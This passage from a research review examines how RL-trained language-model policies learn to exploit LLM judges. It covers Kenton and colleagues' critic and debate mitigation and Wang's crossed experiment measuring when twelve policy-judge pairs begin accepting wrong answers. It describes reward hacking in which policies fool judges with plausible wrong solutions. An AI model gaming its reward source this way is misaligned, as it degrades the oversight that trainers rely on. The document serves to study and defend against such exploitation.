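Here TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a guessing judge scores 0. If 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, its MCC is 0.63. If it later accepts 25 of the wrong ones, its MCC falls to 0.15, although 70% of its verdicts are still correct.

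To weaken the judge, Kenton and colleagues switched off its reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. The policy then exploited it faster. This is good evidence that the judge's quality matters, but the policy was the same in both runs, so weakening the judge also widened the gap between them. We would expect the same result whether the speed depends on the judge's quality alone or on the gap. No run used a judge stronger than the policy, so the experiment also can't show whether exploitation changes in a particular way when the judge is the weaker of the two.

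The policy's accuracy rose almost six points past the judge's own level of around 67% before it declined. This counts against the strictest version of the gap account, in which a judge stops being useful once the policy catches up with it. The judge could still recognize good solutions to some problems that it would probably have failed to solve.

Other influences on speed fit neither account. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policy exploited the judge sooner, even though the judge and starting policy were the same. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between problems, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem, so a policy can learn to fool the judge from relatively few examples.

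They mainly proposed adding a critic, a second role for the same model, which earned reward by persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. The critic also improved during training, so the judge had help from a model as able as the one it was judging. The policy's peak accuracy rose to 74.7%, and the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. The weakened judge needed a further round, in which the policy replied to the critic. Its MCC then started lower than the standard judge's with a critic alone, but fell at about the same rate, and the policy became nearly as accurate. Kenton and colleagues conclude that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start. If so, measurements taken before training will miss part of what determines how long a judge lasts.

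Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that a single policy training on the judge's verdicts learned to exploit the judge in every set-up they tried. They suspect that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something else in the training prevents it. If they are right, a better judge or a larger gap between judge and policy can only delay exploitation.

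### Twelve pairs of policies and judges

Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, named the two accounts and ran a crossed experiment to separate them. Wang first trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 2,000 worked solutions to grade-school maths problems, after which they solved 33% and 61% of new problems respectively. Wang then trained them with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, without a KL penalty, against eight prompted judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The experiment covered 12 of the 16 possible policy-judge pairs, with two to four runs each.

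The judges saw the problem and the solution but no reference, and immediately answered "Yes" or "No". The reward was the judge's confidence in "Yes", adjusted to match how often such answers were right before training.

For each pair, Wang set the threshold for acceptance so that the judge accepted 80% of right answers before training. The measure of exploitation is how far the false-positive rate has risen, as a share of how far it could have risen:

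h = (FPR − FPR before training) / (1 − FPR before training)

At h = 0 the judge is no worse than at the start, and at h = 1 it accepts every wrong answer. The 3B Qwen judge, for instance, accepted 26.5% of the small policy's wrong answers at the start and about 86% at the end, which gives h ≈ 0.81. Onset is the first step at which h reaches a set level and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau is the average of h over steps 101 to 150.

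To define the gap, Wang put both abilities on the logit scale, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy)

The judge's AUC measures how well it separates that policy's right answers from its wrong ones before training. For the 3B Qwen judge and the 0.5B policy, the AUC is 0.844 and the accuracy is 0.33, so

gap = ln(0.844/0.156) − ln(0.33/0.67) ≈ 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40

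For the 7B Qwen judge and the 1.5B policy, the AUC is 0.873 and the accuracy is 0.61:

gap = ln(0.873/0.127) − ln(0.61/0.39) ≈ 1.93 − 0.45 = 1.48

Wang gives this second gap as 1.49, presumably from unrounded figures.

A gap of zero doesn't mean that judge and policy are equally able, because an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, while a policy that solves half of these problems is clearly not guessing. The formula can rank pairs by gap, but it can't identify the gap at which judge and policy are equally able.

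The table gives all 12 pairs, with the gaps worked out from Wang's figures and onset at h = 0.3.

| Policy | Judge | Judge's AUC | Gap | Onset (step) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 2.7 | 49 | 0.37 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 2.4 | 17 | 0.82 |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 2.4 | 23 | 0.67 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 2.3 | 17 | 0.85 |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 1.9 | 19 | 0.83 |
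| 0.5B | OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 1.9 | 13 | 0.99 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 1.8 | 14 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.873 | 1.5 | 45 | 0.41 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.808 | 1.0 | 23 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.702 | 0.4 | 18 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.697 | 0.4 | 34 | 0.80 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.677 | 0.3 | 17 | 0.97 |

### What the crossed pairs show about speed

The two accounts predict different results for the two pairs in the worked example. The gap is larger for the 3B judge with the 0.5B policy, so the gap account predicts that exploitation will start later with that pair, or at least no sooner. But at h = 0.5, the level Wang had chosen in advance, exploitation started at about step 26 with the 3B judge and step 90 with the 7B judge, a ratio of 3.5.

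That ratio probably overstates the difference. The 7B judge's plateau is around 0.4, so only runs that went unusually far reach 0.5. At h = 0.3 the ratio is 2.6, and in KL it is about 2.3, though only two of the four runs with the 7B judge have the necessary KL measurements. A second comparison that Wang had picked in advance points in the same direction. The 1.5B judge with the 0.5B policy has a gap of 1.76 and reached h = 0.5 at step 19, while the 3B judge with the 1.5B policy has a gap of 0.99 and reached it at step 37.

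The faster pair in each comparison has both the weaker judge and the weaker policy, so something about the small policy could also have caused the earlier onset. Comparing the two policies under the same judge tests this and measures c directly. The 1.5B policy always has the smaller gap, so its onset should be earlier if the gap sets the speed. At h = 0.3, its onset was later with three of the four judges that scored both policies. With the fourth, the 7B judge, it was earlier, but by less than the runs could reliably detect.

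The results with the 7B judge give the gap account some support at h = 0.5. The 1.5B policy reached that level at about step 90, and the 0.5B policy at an estimated step 192. But three of the four runs with the 0.5B policy never reached it, so the estimate of 192 depends heavily on the statistical model.

Correlations across all 12 pairs are less conclusive. These are rank correlations, with 95% intervals in brackets:

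| | With judge's AUC | With the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Onset at h = 0.3 | 0.51 (−0.18 to 0.92) | 0.15 (−0.52 to 0.72) |
| Plateau | −0.69 (−0.94 to −0.14) | −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34) |

Only the correlation between plateau and AUC is clearly different from zero. Judges that separated right from wrong answers better before training ended up less deeply fooled. AUC also correlates more strongly with onset than the gap does, but 12 pairs are too few to show that AUC is the better predictor of either onset or plateau.

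This is partly because, for any one policy, the gap is the logit of the judge's AUC minus a constant, so the gap and the AUC rank that policy's judges in the same order. Their rankings can differ only between judge-policy pairs with different policies, and Haosen Wang had only two policies.

AUC also depends partly on the policy. All four judges that scored both policies had a lower AUC on the 1.5B policy's answers, which fits the finding by Zhou, Xu and colleagues that abler models make errors that are harder to catch. So the judge account, as Wang tested it, already includes some effect of the policy's ability.

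### Size and family

Within each family, the policy fooled larger judges less deeply. The plateau for the 0.5B policy fell from 0.98 to 0.82 to 0.37 as the Qwen2.5 judge grew from 1.5 to 3 to 7 billion parameters. From the smaller to the larger judge, it fell from 0.83 to 0.67 for Llama and from 0.99 to 0.85 for OLMo, though the OLMo difference is barely distinguishable from zero. The Qwen comparison is one of the cleaner tests of size among prompted judges because all three judges come from a single release. In the other two families, the larger judge also came from a different release.

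Model family mattered about as much. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the plateau was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. AUC explains only part of this difference. The 3B Qwen judge and the 8B Llama judge had almost the same AUC on the small policy's answers, but their plateaus were 0.82 and 0.67, respectively.

Wang also looked for something better than AUC to measure before training. The most promising of eight candidates was how steeply the chance that an answer is right rises with the judge's score. Wang fixed the prediction formula before testing it on three new judges. The formula ranked two of the three pairs correctly, while AUC ranked all three. With only three judges, a random ranking would do as well as AUC one time in six.

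### Plausible wrong solutions

The exploits were ordinary wrong solutions. In one that the 7B judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but then gave the total as 31. Wang sorted 220 accepted answers by their first error and found that 127 had a wrong plan, 54 had an arithmetic error and 28 misread the problem. None of the 220 relied on odd symbols or empty phrases.

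Exploitation may have begun within 50 steps for every pair because the policies got 39% to 67% of problems wrong. A policy with that error rate writes plausible wrong solutions from the start, so exposure, which Lyu and colleagues used to predict when exploitation begins, would already have been high whatever the gap between judge and policy.

Training with these judges improved the policies little, if at all. Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points for any pair at any check, which is within the range of chance. It fell sharply with weak judges. The small policy dropped from 33% to 9% with the 1.5B Qwen judge and to 2% with the 1B OLMo judge. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges were the problem, at least for that policy. These runs therefore never showed the usual pattern in which true quality rises before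 it falls, and we can't use them to determine which judge would lead to the best policy.

### How far to trust the result

The study used two very small policies, judges with at most 8 billion parameters, one kind of problem and one prompt. None of the judges reasoned before answering. Wang chose the two main comparisons in advance, but only as descriptive ones, and came up with the formula for the gap after most of the results were in.

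An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the code, ran the experiments, computed the statistics and drafted the paper. Wang, the only author, proposed the questions, designed each stage, checked the numbers and read the sampled answers. The paper records every change of plan, including some that weaken its case, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment independently.

The rule that marked answers right or wrong also made mistakes. Wang and the agent read 300 answers that the rule had marked wrong and the judge had accepted, and found that 17 were right. Twelve of these came from the 7B judge with the 1.5B policy. Correcting them lowers that pair's plateau from 0.41 to 0.37, which slightly strengthens the case against the gap account.

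### Above and below parity

The evidence for the gap account concerns policies that are stronger than their judges, while in 11 of Wang's 12 pairs the judge was at least as large as the policy. Both accounts could therefore be right under different conditions. While the judge is more capable than the policy, widening the gap might not matter. Once the policy is clearly more capable, many of its errors will be on problems that the judge can't solve either, and the judge will have little basis for assessing the answer except the policy's own argument.

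Engels and colleagues' model allows for such a change, because a player's rating in a game stops rising once its ability passes one level and stops falling once its ability drops below another. The sudden drops in true reward that Pan and colleagues found also suggest that a policy can cross a threshold. Wang acknowledges that testing two policy sizes can't rule out a threshold.

Wang tested one judge smaller than its policy, pairing the 0.6B Qwen3 model with the 1.5B policy. Exploitation began at about the same step as with the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge, so there was no sign that a smaller judge fails sooner. But the test was weak, because the small judge solved 58.5% of the problems, about as many as the policy despite its size. The plateau with the larger judge was also already 0.97, which left almost no room for a worse result.

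With that policy, the same judge also had nearly the same AUC and gap as the 3B Llama judge, yet exploitation began at step 18 with one judge and step 34 with the other. Neither account predicts that difference. The judges came from different families, which may explain it.

Whether a judge reasons could matter more than whether it matches the policy's ability. Kenton and colleagues' standard judge wrote out long evaluations, so it could use its own skill at mathematics to check a solution. Wang's judges had to answer immediately, so they couldn't work through a problem, even one they were capable of solving. A lead in problem-solving ability may help only if the judge can reason before it answers. Comparing the two studies can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of relative ability, because Wang's judges were mostly larger than the policy and didn't reason, while Kenton and colleagues'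 judge was weaker than the policy and did.

A larger crossed experiment could distinguish these explanations. Researchers could use four sizes of model from one family as both policy and judge, which gives 16 pairs: six with a smaller judge, four with equal sizes and six with a larger judge. If the gap in capability sets the speed, exploitation should begin equally early in pairs with equal gaps. If the judge alone sets it, each judge should last equally long against all four policies. If the rule changes once the policy is more capable than the judge, the choice of policy should matter only in those pairs.

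All the judges would need the same prompt, and the researchers would have to run the whole grid with and without reasoning. They would also need to record how often each policy writes each kind of exploit before training. Otherwise, an existing difference between two policies in how often they write exploits could be mistaken for an effect of ability. It would also help to report when exploitation begins in terms of both KL divergence and training steps.

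At small scale, compute is less of an obstacle than finding a judge that is weaker than the policy but still useful. Each of Wang's later pairs took 2.5 to 4.4 GPU-hours for four runs with the 0.5B policy, so 16 such pairs would take about 40 to 70 GPU-hours, and somewhat more with larger policies. Wang first tried a 0.5B Qwen2.5 model as the weaker judge but rejected it because its AUC was only 0.58, close to guessing. Testing judges well below parity will probably require policies of 7 billion parameters or more, so that a judge can be much weaker than the policy and still tell right answers from wrong ones.

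Kenton and colleagues could add an easier test to their experiment by training a less able policy against the same Flash Lite judge. Under the judge account, this policy should take about as long to exploit the judge as the Flash-class policy did, but under the gap account it should take longer.
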